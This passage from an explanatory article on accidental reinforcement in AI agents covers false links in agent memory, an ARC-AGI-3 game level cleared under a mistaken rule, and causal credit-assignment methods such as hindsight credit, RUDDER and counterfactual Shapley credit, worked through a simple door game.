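The researchers built test questions around such links and tried four memory systems with three language models. The table gives some results for Qwen3.6-27B on simulated household tasks. The last three columns show how often the agent relied on a false link when answering questions designed to make it do so.

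| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Common cause in the records | Common cause missing | Selective storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem, which retrieves similar records | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| AriGraph, which links records in a network | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Memory made the agent better at ordinary tasks but much more prone to false links, because the same search finds both useful and misleading records. If the agent acts on a false link and stores the result, the new record can make the link look stronger next time. This is similar to policy confounding, where an agent's own routine creates the evidence it relies on. In the experiments, one misleading retrieval affected accuracy several steps later, though the agent sometimes partly recovered.

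The researchers' correction, CAMEL, adjusts the numerical representations that memory systems use to compare records. When the agent stores a record, CAMEL subtracts the average representation of the other records from the same step, which removes much of what they share because of their common setting. It also selects which records to keep by how new they are, regardless of whether the attempt succeeded. When the agent retrieves records, CAMEL gives priority to those whose relevance changes little if the setting changes. With AriGraph and a Llama 4 model on the household tasks, reliance on the three types of false link fell from 46.2% to 27.2%, from 61.8% to 42.5% and from 38.7% to 20.3%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 71.6% to 83.2%.

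The agent learns these cues too, although it does so through retrieval instead of reinforcement. A single lucky success could enter memory the same way, but the benchmark tests associations that recur across many records.

### A game level cleared for the wrong reason

When language models play games, a success can also support a mistaken rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games.

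*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's developers at ARC Prize, examines 160 recorded games along with the models' written reasoning. In a game called ka59, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions. Its reasoning wrongly described a click as teleporting the active character, but the level was forgiving enough for the plan to work anyway. The second level required the player to match shapes and push objects. The model used its mistaken rule to plan to fill each target by clicking it, and it never recovered.

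The developers attribute the first win to coincidence, but the model's behaviour isn't a superstition in the strict sense, because the clicks did help to clear the level. The model was wrong only about how they worked. The win also didn't change the model's weights, so no reinforcement took place during the game. The case is closer to the mistaken inferences that Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe in people. This reading depends on the model's written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what determined its moves.

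A first success doesn't always produce the error. In another game, ar25, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level with a correct understanding of its mirrored movement. It also discovered the new rule in the second level, but then began inventing other rules.

Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the benchmark as a whole and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. By contrast, in recorded games the newer GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar game mechanics into useful working models and selected which notes to carry forward as it played, including the rules it had worked out, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The error in ka59 comes from one run of an older model, so it can't show how often current models make the same mistake.

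## Tests of methods that assign credit by cause

Baselines, larger batches, action masking and random actions can all reduce accidental reinforcement, but they don't identify which action caused a reward. Other methods try to do this by estimating what the return would have been if the agent had acted differently, and crediting the action only with the difference. An action that changes nothing should then get no credit, even if the return was high by chance.

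A shorter version of the earlier door game shows how these methods work. The agent makes five yes-or-no decisions, choosing each option with 50% probability. The first decision is whether to open a door, and an open door earns 1 point at the end. The other four are whether to jump, which has no effect. Before the first decision, the game tosses a coin and hides the result, and heads adds 1 point at the end. The average return is therefore 1.

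Suppose the agent opens the door and jumps four times, and the coin lands heads, so the return is 2. A plain policy-gradient update with a baseline of 1 gives each of the five actions a credit of 1, including the four useless jumps.

### Three ways to compute the credit

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare how likely an action was before and after the outcome is known. The first probability is the policy's own, π(a | s). The second, h(a | s, s′), is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached state s′. The credit from a later reward is

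(h(a | s, s′) / π(a | s) − 1) · reward in s′

By Bayes' rule, the ratio h/π also measures how much more likely the agent is to reach s′ if it takes the action. In the door game, the final state shows whether the door is open. If it is, the agent must have opened it, so h is 1 and the credit for opening it is (1/0.5 − 1) × 2 = 2. An open door is no evidence of whether the agent jumped, so h for a jump stays at 0.5 and the credit is (0.5/0.5 − 1) × 2 = 0.

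In the same episode, the action the agent didn't take, leaving the door shut, gets a credit of (0/0.5 − 1) × 2 = −2. Over many episodes, the credit for opening the door averages 0.5, which is its true advantage.

The second method moves a late reward to the step that made it predictable. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a recurrent network to predict the final return after every step, and then replace the game's reward with the change in that prediction. In the door game, the prediction starts at 1, rises to 1.5 when the door opens, and stays there through the four jumps. Opening the door therefore gets 0.5 and each jump gets 0. (The first step also carries the starting prediction of 1, but this is the same for both choices.)

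The episode ends with 2 points, half a point more than predicted, so a correction after the last step adds the half point. This keeps each episode's total reward and the best policy the same. But if the agent learns from the sum of later rewards, that half point still follows every jump and can reinforce it by accident.

Some methods redistribute rewards without looking for causes. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one, IRCR, which spreads the return evenly over all steps, much like the equal division Minsky considered.

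In the third method, counterfactual Shapley credit, Li and colleagues pick a set of actions from an episode, replace them with actions drawn from a baseline policy, and rerun the episode with the same random events. The baseline is usually the agent's current policy. The difference between the original return and the new one measures what the replaced actions contributed together.

The method divides this total using the Shapley value from game theory. An action's Shapley value is the change in the difference when that action joins the set, averaged over every order in which the actions could join. Suppose two switches must both be on to earn 1 point. Turning off either one loses the point, so testing them separately would assign 2 points of credit in total. The Shapley value gives each switch half a point.

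In the door game, replacing a jump never changes the return, so its credit is 0. Replacing the decision to open the door leaves it shut half the time, which loses 1 point each time, so opening the door gets a credit of 0.5. The coin is the same in both runs, so it cancels out.

The table compares the exact credits when the agent opens the door. It leaves out RUDDER's starting prediction and final correction.

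| Method | Opening the door, coin heads | Each jump, coin heads | Opening the door, coin tails | Each jump, coin tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain update, baseline of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Even division (IRCR) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hindsight credit | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RUDDER | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual Shapley credit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

### How a false link can return

The zeros in the table depend on exact probabilities, predictions or averages. In practice, the agent must estimate these from limited experience, so the estimates can contain the same coincidences that mislead an ordinary learner.

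In hindsight credit assignment, the agent has to learn h from its own episodes. If a few lucky episodes raise its estimate of h for jumping before an open door from 50% to 60%, each jump in the example gets credit of (0.6/0.5 − 1) × 2 = 0.4. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists how to learn these probabilities efficiently from limited data as an open question.

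Harutyunyan and colleagues also point out that the estimate of h rises for any action the agent has just taken, whereas the size of a policy update depends on the return. The estimate can therefore rise faster than the policy's own probability of choosing that action. This helped in one of their tests, where a negative predicted return meant that the agent had been choosing the bad action too often, and the faster rise in h discouraged that action. If the predicted return were positive and the action idle, though, the same effect would strengthen whichever choice the agent had recently made more often.

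RUDDER's errors come from its return predictor. If the prediction rises from 1.5 to 1.6 after a jump that didn't affect the return, RUDDER still credits the jump with 0.1 points. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the method can introduce "spurious reward signals". They use a recurrent network partly because its prediction tends to stay the same until it stores something new, while a network without memory has to predict the return afresh at every step.

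A recurrent network can still learn a false link between jumping and high scores if the two happened to occur together in its training episodes. RUDDER also trains more often on episodes whose returns the network predicted badly. This helps it learn about newly discovered rewards, but rare lucky rewards are also hard to predict, so the network may train on those episodes too often.

The replay method needs no learned predictor if it runs every replay to the end, but it usually samples only a few of the possible sets of actions. Suppose it replays the lucky episode once, changing only the door decision, from open to shut. The published formula then gives opening the door a credit of about 4 and each jump a credit of about −1. The jumps' credit is zero only on average over many replays.

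This error depends on how much the replaced actions matter, not on how lucky the episode was. If heads were worth 100 points instead of 1, the plain update would credit each jump with about 50, while the replay would still credit it with about −1.

The replays also don't always keep the same random events. The published procedure reuses a random event only if the replay is in the original state and takes the original action at that moment. Otherwise, the simulator draws a new one. If the door game tossed its coin during the last decision, replacing the last jump with standing still would cause a new toss. That jump would then get an average credit of about 0.19 after heads and −0.19 after tails. These credits cancel out over many episodes, but the replay hasn't fully separated the action's effect from luck. Fixing the game's random seed, where possible, would avoid the problem.

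### Experiments with noise and idle steps

Each method has done well in small tests where an early decision matters and later ones do not. In one of Harutyunyan and colleagues' tests, the first action determines whether the final state brings a reward or a penalty, and the steps in between add only random rewards. An agent using hindsight credit based on the final state handled this noise better than an ordinary policy-gradient agent. A version that used the total return instead did no better than the ordinary agent, because it had to learn to predict the noise.

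Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on a game of 20 moves in which only the first two affect the score. The right pair of moves loses 50 points immediately but earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50. Across 100 trials, RUDDER learned the right pair much faster than the temporal-difference and reward-shaping methods in the comparison.

Li and colleagues varied the conditions more systematically. In their Fork task, the agent makes 100 two-way decisions, and by default only the first one matters. The right choice raises the average final reward from 0 to 1. The reward at every step has random noise with a standard deviation of 10. With their discount factor of 0.99, the first decision changes the expected return by about 0.37, while the noise in the return has a standard deviation of about 66.

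Li and colleagues combined counterfactual Shapley credit with PPO in a method called φ-PPO. They counted a run as a success if the agent chose correctly more than 90% of the time for 200 episodes in a row. Over 1,000 runs per condition in the default task, φ-PPO succeeded in every run, REINFORCE in about 58% and ordinary PPO in 5%. REINFORCE's result is not much better than chance, and Li and colleagues describe its policy as drifting at random. Ordinary PPO mostly failed to learn, which they attribute to its limit on the size of updates.

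They then varied three conditions separately:

| What they varied | Why causal credit should help |
|---|---|
| Amount of noise | Random events that are the same in both runs cancel out |
| Length of the episode | A late reward reaches the first decision without passing through every later step |
| Number of decisions that matter | Idle decisions add less noise to the update |

φ-PPO continued to learn in few episodes across all three sets of tests, while PPO and REINFORCE slowed sharply as conditions got harder. The third benefit shrinks as more decisions matter. If k of T decisions affect the reward, ignoring the others reduces the variance of the update to roughly k/T of its former size. With one causal decision in 100, that is a hundredfold reduction, but with 50 it is only a halving.

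In the earlier test with a Skill branch and a Luck branch, several existing methods matched or beat φ-PPO without added noise. When Li and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, φ-PPO did better than all ten alternatives, including RUDDER and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023), a version of hindsight credit designed to be more stable. The original hindsight method failed even without noise. Both branches end in states that look the same, so one can't tell from the final state which branch the agent chose.

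In a third test, the agent must make up to 25 correct choices in a row, and at each step it can instead take a smaller reward and end the episode. Every agent started with one perfect episode in its replay buffer. The existing methods failed by 15 steps, and φ-PPO kept succeeding beyond 10 only when it also trained more often on episodes with large causal credits. This is good evidence that the method handles delayed rewards, but it doesn't test accidental reinforcement because the task has no idle decisions.

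### The cost of replaying games

With one replay per episode, φ-PPO simulates twice as many steps per episode as PPO. In the Fork task it needed only a quarter as many episodes, so it simulated half as many steps in total. In the test with 25 choices, it made 16 replays per episode and simulated more steps in total than PPO, even though it needed fewer episodes.

φ-PPO also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. A game developer can often provide one, but doing so is harder if the agent plays against people or depends on an outside server. Li and colleagues tested φ-PPO only on small tasks and left Atari games for future work.

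RUDDER doesn't need replays, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested it on Atari games. It scored higher than their PPO agent in 29 of 52 games and lower in 23. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that favourable to RUDDER would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The gains were larger in four games the researchers chose for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where the network moved reward to the actions that steered the ball. Success in small tests with many idle steps therefore doesn't guarantee a large improvement in ordinary games.

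### Hidden causes of both action and reward

Sometimes a hidden condition affects both what an agent does and how well it scores. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment when they suspect a severe illness. The treatment may help, but it looks harmful in the records because the sickest patients receive it, and more records of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

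The algorithm CAE-PPO infers a hidden condition from the course of an episode before it estimates an action's advantage. It was tested on two bandit tasks and on versions of the grid game FrozenLake and blackjack, all with added hidden causes. It closed 101% of the gap between a standard agent and an "oracle" that served as the upper reference point. If the oracle knew the hidden condition, the extra 1% is more likely to be chance than a real improvement over the oracle.

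The result suggests that counterfactual estimates can correct false links between actions and rewards that persist even with more play. This is only indirect evidence about superstition, because the tasks test whether an agent can account for a hidden cause, not whether it stops a useless behaviour.

### Removing a habit that gets no credit

Even perfect causal credit doesn't remove an existing habit. If an agent already jumps 90% of the time and every jump gets a credit of zero, the updates for those jumps leave the probability at 90%. φ-PPO also includes a small bonus for varied behaviour, which pushes idle choices back towards equal probabilities. In the door game, that would reduce jumping only to about 50%.

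A useful action can also get a credit near zero. When the agent's own policy is the baseline, an action it nearly always takes gets little credit, because the replacement is usually the same action. If the agent opens the door 99% of the time, opening it gets a credit of only 0.01. Li and colleagues show how much the baseline matters in a game where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door to reach a goal. All 13 steps of the best route get similar credit when the baseline is random play. The steps after the door get almost none when the baseline is a program that can already navigate but ignores walls. A developer looking for useless actions should therefore compare them with a policy that often does something else.

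A penalty of 0.1 points per jump, like the one in the timer game, would discourage jumping, but slowly. With the plain softmax policy from the earlier examples and a step size of 0.1, jumping would take about 1,300 rounds to fall from 90% to 10% if every update equalled its average. Noise from lucky rewards can hide such a small penalty in the short run, so the penalty works better when combined with a method that accurately assigns credit by cause.

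To discourage a useless action, a penalty has to apply to the action itself rather than to each step. In one of their tests, Harutyunyan and colleagues subtract 1 point per step, which encourages the agent to take a shortcut. This wouldn't discourage useless jumping, because the agent would lose the same point by standing still.

The agent may then do too little. Suppose it loses 0.1 points each time it opens a chest, and one chest in 20 contains 1 point. The average chest contains 0.05 points, which is less than the penalty, so the agent learns to leave them all shut and misses about 5 points per 100 chests. This is the same trade-off as in Foster and Kokko's inequality for animals.

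A penalty for each action can also stop an agent from learning a useful skill. If an untrained agent hits a 1-point target with one shot in 50, a penalty of 0.1 per shot means that firing loses points on average. With practice, the agent might hit with every second shot and gain 0.4 points per shot after the penalty, but it may stop firing before then. The penalty for unnecessary tool calls described earlier reduces this risk because it does not apply to necessary calls.

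In a game, the developer could wait until the agent plays well, then add a very small penalty for each action and raise it gradually. The score, not counting the penalty, should stay level while the agent drops useless actions and fall once it starts dropping useful ones, so the developer could stop raising the penalty when the score starts to fall.
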